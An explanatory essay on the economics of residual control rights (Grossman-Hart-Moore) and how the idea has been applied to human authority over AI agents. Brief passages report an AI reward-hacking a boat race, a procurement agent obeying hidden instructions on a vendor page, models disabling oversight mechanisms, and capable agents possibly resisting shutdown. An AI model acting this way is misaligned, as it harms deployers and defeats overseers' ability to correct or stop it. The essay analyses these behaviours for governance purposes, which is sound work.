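# Residual control rights as a model for human authority over AI

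## Residual control rights in the economics of the firm

A residual control right is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The idea comes from the economics of the firm. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, used it to explain why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the argument to many people and many assets. Economists call this the property-rights theory of the firm, or the Grossman-Hart-Moore model.

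The term "residual control rights" has since entered discussions of artificial intelligence. Nobody can write instructions that cover every situation an AI system may face, so some authors have proposed that people keep the right to decide what the instructions leave open, including the right to stop or overrule the system. Readers need some knowledge of the original theory to judge these proposals, because its conclusions depend on fairly specific assumptions about owners, courts and bargaining.

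### Gaps, specific rights and residual rights

A complete contract would specify what each party must do and pay in every possible situation. Actual contracts are incomplete, leaving some situations unsettled. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the printed version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) remarks that lawyers had long known this, while the formal economics of the early 1980s dealt only with complete contracts.

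Grossman and Hart attribute gaps in contracts to the cost of specifying in advance what should happen in every possible situation. Suppose a buyer may need a special service from a supplier, and the right service differs in each of a thousand situations. To cover them all at the start, the two would have to work out and describe a thousand services. Once one situation has arisen, only a few details matter, and a short agreement can settle them. So the parties may know that a gap will open, and have a fair idea of what it will cost them, but still be unable to write the clause that would close it.

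A specific right is a decision right that the contract spells out and assigns. A power plant that buys coal from a mine could, for example, obtain the right to choose which part of the mine the coal comes from. This is sensible for any single right, but a mine has many features that might matter in different circumstances, and at some point it becomes cheaper to buy every right except those the contract assigns to somebody else. The buyer then holds the residual control right, and Grossman and Hart define ownership as the purchase of such rights. The holder can decide without pointing to any clause.

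Their simplest illustration is a contract between a publisher and a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't cover. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more copies.

Ownership in this sense has limits. A firm that has pledged a machine as collateral may need its lender's permission to sell it. The definition also doesn't depend on job titles. Grossman and Hart compare insurance companies that sell through employees with companies that sell through independent agents, and they focus on who owns the list of clients. They would count a company that owned the list and its agents' other important assets as no less integrated than one with a sales force of employees. Hart and Moore narrow the idea further, giving an owner only the power to exclude other people from the asset. Any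 influence the owner has over those people comes from their need to use it.

### The power plant and the coal mine

In Hart's main example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The owners sign a long-term contract that fixes quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract permits the mine to supply it.

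The two sides can renegotiate, but the mine's owner has the stronger bargaining position. Bringing coal from a different mine might be very expensive for the plant, so the mine's owner can ask a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Economists call this hold-up, which means using control over something another party has come to depend on to get a better deal from that party. The plant's owner was exposed to this demand because the plant's location is a relationship-specific investment, meaning money or effort that is worth more inside one relationship than outside it.

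The risk of hold-up can do damage long before anyone makes a demand. The plant's owner can see the danger at the outset, even without knowing that ash will be the problem, and may choose a site midway between several mines. The owner then never makes the efficient investment, even though nobody is held up, and coal costs more to transport for as long as the plant runs.

Buying the mine in advance solves this problem. The plant's owner then holds the residual control right over the mine, which means the owner can order the manager to dig low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. This makes it safe to build the plant next to the mine.

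The purchase also gives the mine's manager less reason to look for improvements. Before the sale she owned the mine, so she could try a better way of working it and keep the proceeds. Now she is an employee who needs permission, and she can foresee that her employer may veto the idea or demand a share of the gains for approving it. Grossman and Hart argue that the new owner cannot make a binding promise to leave good managers alone and step in only over ash, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody was able to specify beforehand.

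The mine's owner could instead buy the plant. She could then have the boiler modified to take high-ash coal, and the plant's manager would have to ask her permission. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, identifies the original contribution as explaining both the benefits and the costs of merging firms by a single force. Both arise because two people cannot each have the final say over the same mine. Earlier writers had explained the benefits by one mechanism and the costs by a quite different one, such as managers' limited attention.

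### A model with numbers

A small example shows how large these effects can be. One party, the investor, spends an amount i, and the joint surplus from working with a second party is 8√i. The parties cannot write the investment into the contract, and they bargain over the surplus after it is made. Under the usual rule, described in the survey of evidence *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007), each party receives what it could get without an agreement plus half of what the agreement adds.

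The investment that is best for the two together maximises 8√i − i. An extra unit of investment raises the surplus by 4/√i and costs 1, so the best investment is where 4/√i = 1, which gives √i = 4 and i = 16. The surplus is then 32 and the net gain is 16.

Now suppose the investor does not own the asset that the work requires and can earn nothing without the other party. The investor expects half the surplus, 4√i, but pays the whole cost, and so maximises 4√i − i. This is greatest when 2/√i = 1, which gives i = 4. The surplus is then 16 and the net gain is 12. If the investor spent the full 16, their half of the surplus of 32 would only cover what they spent.

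Suppose the investor owns the asset and could earn 4√i with it alone. Agreement would add another 4√i, of which the investor gets half. The investor therefore receives 4√i + 2√i = 6√i and chooses i to maximise 6√i − i. This requires 3/√i = 1, so i = 9, the surplus is 8√i = 24 and the net gain is 24 − 9 = 15.

| Case | What the investment maximises | Investment | Joint surplus | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
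| Best for both together | 8√i − i | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Investor does not own the asset | 4√i − i | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Investor owns the asset | 6√i − i | 9 | 24 | 15 |

The owner never works alone, because the two always reach an agreement. Ownership matters because of the bargaining position it provides. It also falls short of the ideal, since 9 is less than 16.

With the same figures, the investor would buy the asset from the other party. Without ownership, the investor ends up with 4 (half of 16, less the cost of 4) and the other party with 8. With ownership, the investor ends up with 9 and the other party with 6. The investor gains 5 from owning the asset and the other party loses 2, so any price between 2 and 5 makes both better off.

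The example so far assumes that only one side invests. Suppose the second party can also spend j, which adds 4√j to the joint surplus, and could earn 2√j alone if it had the asset. By the same steps, it invests 2.25 as owner, for a net gain of 3.75, and 1 as non-owner, for a net gain of 3. The total is 15 + 3 = 18 if the first party owns the asset and 12 + 3.75 = 15.75 if the second party does. The first party should own the asset because its investment is worth more, even though the second party then invests less.

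### Who should own what

Hart and Moore use the example of a yacht to show that investment is only one consideration in deciding who should own an asset. A chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100. The skill is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else, and it can only be used on this yacht. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the customer and expects a third of the 240. That is 80, less than the cost of learning, so the chef does not learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

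Ownership by the chef would work equally well so far. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on something worth a further 240 to this customer, such as studying the history of the local islands. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper would get only a third of the 240, less than the cost of 100, and so doesn't invest. If the customer owns it, the chef and the skipper both invest. The customer should therefore own the yacht, despite investing nothing, because nobody can create value without the customer. Hart and Moore show more generally that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. If everyone is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference.

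Hart and Moore also show that strictly complementary assets, which are useless apart, should have one owner. Suppose the chef owns the yacht's galley, the skipper owns its hull, and other customers can now hire the yacht. Each man needs the other's consent to get any value from his own effort, and expects to keep half of that value. If the chef owns the hull as well, he keeps the whole return on his effort, and the skipper is no worse off because he had to deal with the chef anyway. The customer also has one owner to bargain with instead of two. For similar reasons, Hart and Moore advise against giving several people a veto over the same asset and against giving control to outsiders who contribute nothing. When a group is important but no single member is essential, they recommend majority voting.

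Hart also applies the theory to public services, in work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons. Government contracts with prison companies go into detail on food, hygiene and health care, but are much less complete on the use of force and the quality of guards. A private contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, much as the mine's owner can dig high-ash coal, and prisoners and the public suffer the consequences. A government that owns the prison can forbid this. But a private warden has more reason to develop a good rehabilitation programme. The three economists conclude that the case for private provision is weak in maximum-security prisons and may be stronger in halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem.

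### What the theory assumes

In the basic model, both sides see a gap in the contract when it appears and know the same things about it. They bargain at no cost and have enough money to pay each other, so they always arrive at the efficient choice, even if the wrong party holds the control rights. If low-ash coal is better overall, the mine will produce it whoever the owner is, and ownership determines only who pays whom. All the waste comes from investments that people made, or failed to make, before the gap appeared. Moore considers this a weakness of the model because bad decisions after the gap appears seem to him the bigger problem in practice. He also reports de Meza and Lockwood's finding that a different bargaining game can radically change the model's predictions.

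The parties must also be unable to contract on at least part of the investments. If the parties in the numerical example could write "invest 16" into an enforceable contract, ownership would not matter. In the coal example, a contract might well specify where the plant stands, but a court could hardly establish whether the plant's owner had installed a boiler suited to that mine's coal.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a difficult objection, which Hart sets out in detail. Fully rational parties could replace ownership with a procedure written into the contract. The mine's manager announces her costs and receives a payment that depends on them. If the plant's owner challenges her figure, she pays a large fine and then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between their two claims. If she supplies it, she has shown that she exaggerated. If she refuses, the challenge has failed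 and the owner must also pay a fine of the same size. Under these rules she does best by telling the truth, and it doesn't matter who owns what. Hart knows of no contract that uses such a procedure. He concludes that real parties are not fully rational, and he dropped that assumption in later work. The theory therefore lacks an agreed explanation of why contracts are incomplete, although hardly anyone doubts that they are.

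Finally, ownership has to be effective. A court enforces it, and Hart and Moore rule out secret transfers of assets. Inside the firm, subordinates have to carry out the owner's orders. Grossman and Hart say in a footnote that this takes no special skill and many subordinates are available, so none of them is in a position to refuse or to argue about terms. Hart says that if the mine could not run without its present manager, buying it would achieve little, because her skill does not come with the mine and she could demand a huge pay rise before switching to low-ash coal.

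### Evidence and a criticism

Hart cites studies of trucking and shoe manufacturing as evidence that ownership affects investments that contracts cannot cover. The trucking research includes *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004), which used US census surveys covering about 19,000 tractor-trailers in 1987 and 35,000 in 1992. In this industry, a truck's owner has the final say over how it is used, a convention known as "no forced dispatch". A driver who owns the truck takes care of it, but can refuse a return load that the dispatcher has found. A driver who works for the company has less reason to avoid wearing out the engine, and for a long time the company could not observe how he drove.

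On-board computers changed that by recording speed, braking and fuel use. Almost no trucks had them in 1987, but by 1992 nearly 35 per cent of company-driven trucks on hauls of 500 miles or more did. Over the same years, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 per cent. When Baker and Hubbard compared similar groups of hauls, they found that driver ownership declined with the adoption of the computers, particularly on long hauls. The theory predicts this, because once good driving can be written into a contract, there is less reason for the driver to own the truck. The finding supports a variant of the original model, though, because Baker and Hubbard's explanation also relies on costly haggling over return loads, which Grossman and Hart assume away.

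Christopher Woodruff's shoe study found that manufacturers were less likely to own their retailers where fashions changed often. Lafontaine and Slade count this in favour of the property-rights theory, since a retailer's knowledge of customers is worth more when tastes shift quickly. Their overall verdict in 2007 was cautious, as very few studies had tested the theory directly. Where the theory disagreed with its main rival, which holds that firms merge to avoid costly disputes, the evidence on manufacturers and their suppliers mostly favoured the rival. The evidence on retailing and franchising was more favourable to Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory.

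Foss and Foss (1999), in *Understanding Ownership*, make a more basic criticism of the definition itself. They object that the theory treats ownership as perfectly enforceable and contracts as imperfectly enforceable, without a good reason for the difference. They regard property as a bundle of rights to use a thing, to earn from it and to dispose of it. Other people can take some of these rights, which they call appropriable control rights, whenever the owner cannot easily watch them or prove what they did. An employee who shirks has taken one. A company driver who speeds and then takes a long rest has also taken one, because he is deciding how hard to use a truck he doesn't own.

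Foss and Foss want to supplement the Grossman-Hart-Moore model, not reject it. Still, the objection seems strong given the trucking evidence, because the companies owned their trucks all along but gained control over the driving only when they could observe it.

### AI agents and their instructions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as using software or making purchases. Its deployer is the organisation that uses it, as distinct from the developer that built it. The deployer directs the agent with written instructions, which are incomplete for much the same reasons as a coal contract.

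Suppose an agent reorders a company's office supplies from a list of approved sellers, within a monthly budget. One month the usual paper is out of stock, and an approved seller offers a substitute at a lower price, within the budget, but on a subscription that renews every year. The agent's instructions don't cover subscriptions. Whoever wrote them could easily have added a rule, but only by thinking of subscriptions in advance, along with substitute goods, deposits, changed delivery addresses and many other things that may never come up. A general instruction such as "buy sensibly" would apply to all of these cases, but in most of them it wouldn't determine what the agent should do.

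When the printer's contract doesn't cover a job, nothing happens until the owner of the press agrees to run it. An agent in the middle of a task, however, can accept the subscription within seconds, and the deployer may first learn of it from the invoice. A person who held the residual control right could forbid the purchase, cancel it or choose another seller, even though no instruction mentioned subscriptions.

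## How the idea has been applied to AI systems

Few authors have tried to apply the property-rights theory to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is an early and detailed attempt. It compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores a system's actions during training. Reward functions, like contracts, have gaps. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, without finishing the race.

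Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace these gaps to much the same causes as gaps in contracts. Sometimes designers fail to think of a situation or decide that covering it would take too much work. In other cases, nobody knows how to make a machine learn what matters, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare to a contract term that no court could check. They conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

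### Property rights as a reward

When a manager's decisions that aren't covered by the contract matter more to joint profit than the owner's do, the theory implies that it may be best to sell her the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what it would mean to sell the firm to an AI system. Because an owner receives the profits, they interpret "property rights" for an AI as a reward that depends on the results of the whole enterprise. A system that tags photographs on a social network might earn reward for the network's size, advertising revenue and success in recruiting staff, and lose reward for bad publicity. Google's software once tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures, so a system with the wider reward would have had a reason to avoid the mistake.

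This proposal transfers the owner's income but doesn't settle who has final authority. A news feed could be rewarded for serving Facebook's broad interests and still be subject to a manager who can switch it off. The broader reward would also be incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate selling the firm with giving a robot the true human utility function, which nobody can write down. Rewarding network size and advertising revenue covers more of Facebook's interests than rewarding correct tags, but not all of them.

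They separately discuss control rights, which they define as authority over whatever no enforceable contract governs, the same thing as residual control rights. They consider these rights mainly for future systems that could resist changes to their reward or evade shutdown, and describe this part of their work as more speculative.

### Dividing decisions between people and agents

Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the implications of incomplete contracting for large language models as underexplored. In the same year Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, proposed that designers should allocate residual control rights between people and AI agents. The authors, who work at IBM Research, would let agents keep four kinds of decision:

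- local decisions under severe time pressure, such as swerving to avoid a collision
- tasks that need heavy computation
- routine decisions with clear measures of success and limited risk
- decisions that depend on information only the agent has

People would keep control over long-term strategy, new tasks that call for value judgements, and decisions with serious or irreversible safety risks. An agent that was unsure would pass the decision to a person early enough for them to understand it and act.

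The division seems sensible, but it rests on a different principle from the original theory. The original theory gives control to the people whose investments most need protection, while Miehling and colleagues give it to whoever is better at making the decision. Their categories also work more like specific rights than residual ones, because they assign decisions in advance by type. The office-supplies agent's paper subscription is a cheap, routine purchase but also a new kind of commitment. Whoever decides which category it belongs to has the residual control right in the strict sense.

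Miehling and colleagues also acknowledge that many small, low-risk decisions can add up to a large one. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example in which a manufacturer lets an agent reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review.

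They also offer a formula for how much people should review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how far errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

This is lowest where a = (c − h)/(2βh), if that value is between 0 and 1. Suppose a review costs 10 and β is 1.5. If h is 3, then a = 7/9, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. If h is 8, then a = 2/24, and they should review nearly all of them. Once h reaches 10, they should review everything. Without any spread of errors (β = 0), a harm of 3 would never justify a review costing 10, so the spread is the only reason to check in this example. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these quantities, so a company can't yet use the formula to set its own limit.

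### Advice from AI and unforeseen uses of data

Other work applies residual control to settings where an AI system advises people or uses their data. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies it to agents that act through a user's account on someone else's platform. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) considers organisations that take advice from a commercial model. The organisation writes the prompts and its staff ask the questions, but the vendor has already trained the model to favour certain values, and the organisation cannot undo that training. Park calls this "stacked delegation".

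Park tested it with 20 business dilemmas, each offering a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or stop and find the source. Park put each dilemma to the models neutrally and then with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, collecting 50 answers each time. The table covers only dilemmas in which a model at first preferred the cautious option or was evenly split.

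| Model | Cases in which pressure reversed the majority answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama results are the most informative because the models share an architecture but differ in their later training. The experiment is limited, since all four models are small and Park added pressure without ever telling a model which option the company had chosen. A manager who wanted to keep the factory running could also ignore the advice. The organisation therefore keeps its right to decide but lacks full control over the advice it uses to make decisions.

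Darapaneni and colleagues apply the theory to personal data. Someone who agrees today to a company's use of their data cannot foresee every use the company will think of in five years, so somebody must hold the right to decide about new uses. The researchers expect a company with this right to exploit individuals. If individuals hold the right instead, each new use requires a request, and people tire of reading these requests. A regulated intermediary could decide for individuals, but might serve its own interests or those of the companies it deals with. India's data protection law of 2023 gives the right to individuals and lets them exercise it through registered "consent managers". This application stays close to the original theory because every candidate for the right is a person or an organisation that can bargain, pay and go to court.

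### Matching the parts of the theory

In the example of the power plant and the coal mine, an AI agent could correspond to either the mine, an asset that people own and argue over, or the mine's manager, who acts when the contract doesn't say what to do.

| Part of the theory | AI as the mine | AI as the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Agreement between developer and deployer | Instructions or reward function |
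| Asset | The AI system | Accounts and tools that the agent uses |
| Owner | Developer or deployer | Deployer |
| Investment | Training the system, or reorganising work around it | None by the agent on its own account |
| Bargaining | Between the companies | None |
| Court | Can bind both companies | Can bind only the people around the agent |

The theory carries over fairly well if the AI is treated as an asset, like a mine, because the parties are still people and companies. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) applies the theory's reasoning about investment to an imagined autonomous AI called Orphan that discovers valuable intellectual property. It argues that the property should belong to Parent, the company behind Orphan, because Parent would otherwise spend less on developing Orphan's abilities. The theory fits least well in defining what the owner owns, since a developer can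 keep the model and sell only access to it, or let many customers use copies at once.

Even the contract is a poor match when the AI is treated as the manager. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her way, she walks around it, though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that courts, employers and other people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. The difference is probably smaller for today's agents, which have learned from human writing that people don't want vases broken. But an agent that avoids the vase does so because of its training, not because it expects to be blamed for the damage.

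The mismatch over investment matters more. Taking control away from the mine's manager weakened her reason to look for improvements. An AI agent has no savings or career at stake, so this drawback largely disappears, and the theory would then imply that people should keep every residual right. That conclusion leaves out the problems that worry Miehling and colleagues, such as a person's slowness in an emergency, which are unrelated to investment.

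Bargaining, which always leads to the efficient decision in the basic model, also doesn't carry over to AI agents. An AI agent has no wealth, cannot buy the asset, and doesn't negotiate over who should own it. There is no hold-up in the usual sense, because the agent isn't asking for a better deal, but bargaining also can't correct bad decisions. If the office-supplies agent accepts the wrong subscription, the harm comes from the decision itself, which is the kind of harm Moore thought the original model neglected.

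Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that something like bargaining could return with more powerful systems. People might have to "buy out" a system powerful enough to resist a new reward, by making the change worthwhile under the old one. The old reward would then be the starting point for bargaining, much as an existing contract is when two companies renegotiate, although the designer would offer the system reward rather than money.

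The last mismatch concerns courts. Nobody can currently sue an AI agent, and a court order cannot bind one directly. A judge can order the deployer to stop the agent or the developer to withdraw it, but the order works only if they can carry it out. Giving AI systems property and legal standing would change several of these mismatches, but whether people should do so is a separate question.

### Kolt on incentives, monitoring and enforcement

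Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, raises similar doubts based on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In the preprint, Kolt (2025) ranks Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper among the most important earlier work, but says that it leaves out agency law and predates current methods of building AI agents. American agency law requires both the principal, who gives the authority, and the agent to be persons or bodies with legal capacity. Despite its more hopeful title, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) also opens with a definition in which one person acts subject to another's right of control.

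Kolt doubts that the usual tools for controlling human agents will work on AI agents. Profit shares and fines influence people who want money, but AI agents aren't motivated by money by default. Designers might be able to give an agent an interest in its own funds, but that would create a conflict of interest with the person it works for, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, which bonuses wouldn't fix. Motivation still matters, however. Miehling and colleagues cite experiments in which models disabled oversight mechanisms that interfered with their goals.

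Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can act faster than people can follow, and a supervisor may be unable to judge a decision even after seeing it. Other AI systems could monitor them, but Kolt warns that these may fail in the same ways. He accepts that agents can keep far more detailed records than human workers do. Even good monitoring only identifies a problem, and someone still has to act on it.

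When a human agent misbehaves, the principal can end the relationship, and courts can also impose fines or prison sentences. These penalties don't deter an AI system that values neither money nor freedom. The principal can still end the relationship with an AI agent, but Kolt says that this may be very disruptive if the agent runs something important, and that a capable agent might resist.

Kolt's doubts about incentives matter to the ownership model mainly if the AI is treated as the manager, because an asset such as a coal mine doesn't need to be motivated. His doubts about termination matter whether the AI is treated as the manager or the asset, because an owner who cannot stop the AI has little control over it, whatever the contract says.

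### Legal rights and practical power

A deployer's "right" to control an AI agent can mean a legal right against other people, so that a developer who blocks a shutdown order has broken a contract. It can also mean practical power over the agent, so that the agent stops when somebody gives the order.

Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, makes a similar distinction for property in general between legal rights, which the state assigns to a person, and economic rights, which are the person's ability, in expected terms, to use or exchange a thing. Barzel regards economic rights as what people ultimately want and legal rights as a means of getting them.

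*Economic Property Rights*, a book chapter that develops the distinction between legal and economic rights, says that a person can have either one without the other. A thief can use stolen goods without any legal right to them, and someone with every legal right to walk through Central Park at 11 pm may be robbed there. The chapter measures the strength of an economic right by the probability that a person's choice will take effect, which it says can be reduced by other people's interference or by nature's, such as deer eating a garden. An AI agent that carries on after an order to stop is hard to place in either category, though, like a deer, it can't be sued.

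On this measure, the manufacturer in Darapaneni and colleagues' example had the full legal right to forbid all forty orders but almost no practical power to do so, because nobody looked at them until the end of the month. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks, which undo a system's actions, might not work on AI agents. A rollback may be impossible if the agent has done something irreversible.

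Some scholars object to Barzel's terms. Hodgson argues that control of a resource is possession, and that property requires rights with legal backing. Cole and Peter Grossman (not the Grossman of the Grossman-Hart model) warn in *The Meaning of Property Rights* that economists' unusual definitions cause confusion between disciplines and could lead to poor policy. Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, replies that both of his terms describe behaviour, not what ought to happen. Hodgson's usage is safer for AI, where the terms "legal right" and "practical power" would avoid two mistakes. Calling a working off switch a "right" suggests that it has legal backing, and calling a contract clause "control" suggests that the machine will obey.

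The questions about legal rights are who owns an AI capability, which people have the final say over it, whether an AI system should hold rights itself, and how the law should protect an override. The questions about practical power are whether the person in charge knows enough to intervene and whether an AI system would accept being overruled.

An instruction that forbids an AI agent from taking unlisted actions helps to settle who is at fault afterwards, but software permissions determine whether the agent can take them. Similarly, a contract clause may entitle a company to take an operation back from an AI vendor, but the company also needs the passwords and people who can do the work. If the company never uses the clause, it may still be valid long after those people have left.

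## AI capability as an asset that can be owned and copied

When a company buys a coal mine, the mine's manager can resign the next day and take her knowledge of it with her. Economists call human skill inalienable because its holder cannot transfer it to another owner, while a mine or a machine is alienable. The property-rights theory of the firm depends on this difference. Trained AI models blur the difference because their skill is contained in a file that an owner can sell, copy or delete.

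### Why employers have only indirect control

Hart and Moore suspect that an owner's authority always depends on some non-human asset, because a boss has no direct control over workers' human capital "in the absence of slavery".

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued that an employer has no more power over an employee than a shopper has over a grocer, since both the employer and the shopper can only ask for what they want and go elsewhere if refused. Hart and Moore reply that a shopper who goes elsewhere gives up the whole store, including its manager, staff and premises, while the store's owner can dismiss the manager and keep everything else. A manager who wants to keep working there therefore has a reason to please the owner, though a weaker one if other stores would hire him on the same terms.

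Hart and Moore's *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1991; journal version 1994) calculates what a worker's freedom to leave can cost. In the paper's model, an entrepreneur has a profitable project but not enough money to start it. If he breaks the loan agreement, the lender can seize the project's equipment but cannot take his private savings or make him work.

In one of their examples, the project earns 10 in each of three periods if the entrepreneur runs it, and the equipment could earn 4 a period without him. The interest rate is zero. He would like to promise the lender as much of the 30 as the loan requires. But at the start of the last period he can threaten to quit, and the two would then bargain and split the 10 equally. He therefore cannot credibly promise more than 5 for that period, or more than 15 for all three. If the equipment could earn 6 a period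 without him, the lender would refuse anything less than 6, and the limit would rise to 18.

In general, the lender can count on the larger of half the remaining returns and what the equipment would earn without the entrepreneur. If that amount is 18, a project that costs 20 and returns 30 goes ahead only if he can contribute at least 2 himself, and if it is 15, he needs at least 5. The loan contract has no gaps in this example, so the problem comes entirely from his freedom to leave.

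Now suppose a trained AI model provides the skill behind the project, and the lender can seize the model along with the equipment. The lender could run the project without the borrower and earn close to 10 a period, less running costs. The borrower could then credibly promise nearly all of the 30.

### Skill in a file

The skill of an AI model lies mainly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, or run a thousand copies at once. If an update makes the model worse, the owner can go back to the previous version. An employer can retrain an employee who has picked up bad habits, but cannot restore him to an earlier state.

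Hart and Moore's 1990 theory assumes that people invest in their own abilities, which they keep no matter who owns the assets, whereas the money and effort spent on training a model improve the file itself. Hart and Moore acknowledge that some of their conclusions may fail when investment improves the asset, including their advice against giving two people a veto over it. If two people build something together for sale but only one owns it, the owner will receive all the proceeds and the other will have no reason to contribute, so joint ownership may work better.

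Suppose a hospital labels scans that a developer uses to train a diagnostic model. If the developer alone owns the model, it can sell the model without the hospital's help. The hospital then has little reason to label the scans carefully, unless the two can write a contract that specifies the quality of the labels and a way to check it.

### Local knowledge and central ownership

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use property-rights theory in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* to ask who should control a business once AI can record what its workers know. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because much of it is local and hard to put into words.

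The framework has a headquarters and two local managers. In the main example, the headquarters runs a café franchise and each manager runs one café. As in the original theory, the three parties first agree on who will own the cafés, then invest (for example, by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat), and finally bargain over the surplus. The two managers cannot do business together without the headquarters.

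The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more an investment is worth when it can draw on both cafés instead of one. The autonomy parameter, α, is the share of an investment's value that a manager could obtain alone with her own café. An extra unit of her effort adds v when she works with headquarters and one café, and V when all three parties work together.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the surplus by averaging what each party contributes over every order in which the three might join the business. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, and can then only work alone. In a third of them she joins last, and in the remaining sixth she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. Her return on an extra unit of effort is therefore

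V/3 + λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and

V/3 + v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own them.

Everyone invests more under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so central ownership can still be better when λ is below the threshold if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next add local knowledge, using an approach from Brynjolfsson's earlier paper *Information Assets, Technology and Organization*. Each café is now useless without its manager's knowledge, which only she can own. If headquarters owns both cafés and one manager is absent, her café adds nothing, and the advantage of coordination drops out of the calculation. A manager's return under central ownership falls to V/3 + v/6, while headquarters has the same incentive to invest whoever owns the cafés.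 The managers should therefore own them, however large λ is.

The table gives the manager's return for v = 60 and α = 0.2, leaving out V/3 because it is the same in every case.

| Case | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can be transferred, λ = 1.5 | 15 | 16 |
| Knowledge can be transferred, λ = 1.6 | 16 | 16 |
| Knowledge can be transferred, λ = 1.8 | 18 | 16 |
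| Knowledge cannot be transferred, any λ | 10 | 16 |

AI can move a business out of the bottom row. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe AI systems that make old records searchable, learn experts' methods from transcripts of their work, and find patterns no person could have found. Once headquarters can obtain the manager's knowledge, it can own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

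They also consider how much information headquarters can handle. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate only K, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, the threshold falls from about 2.5 to about 1.24 if headquarters can coordinate all ten cafés instead of five. AI that processes more information therefore strengthens the case for central ownership, even if local knowledge was already transferable.

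The evidence for this shift comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie company built a computer system that told each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, leaving managers to carry out the plan. Single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. The cookie stores illustrate the mechanism well, but the national figures are weaker evidence because large chains have other advantages, such as buying more cheaply.

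### Reasons control might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. People may remain better at rare cases, for which there is little data, and at reading faces and voices. Signals also take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act before instructions can arrive from Earth. Even AI agents that deal only with one another would have incomplete contracts, and might need residual control rights when something unforeseen happened. Laws may also require human decisions, and people may prefer them, for example when a judge passes sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy, though not necessarily at a steady pace.

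In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, Goldfarb argues that knowledge could just as easily move from headquarters to local operators. In a franchise, much of the knowledge that is hard to write down concerns marketing and supply chains and is held at headquarters, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. An independent café owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge may also become transferable, but still expect central control where coordination matters a great deal.

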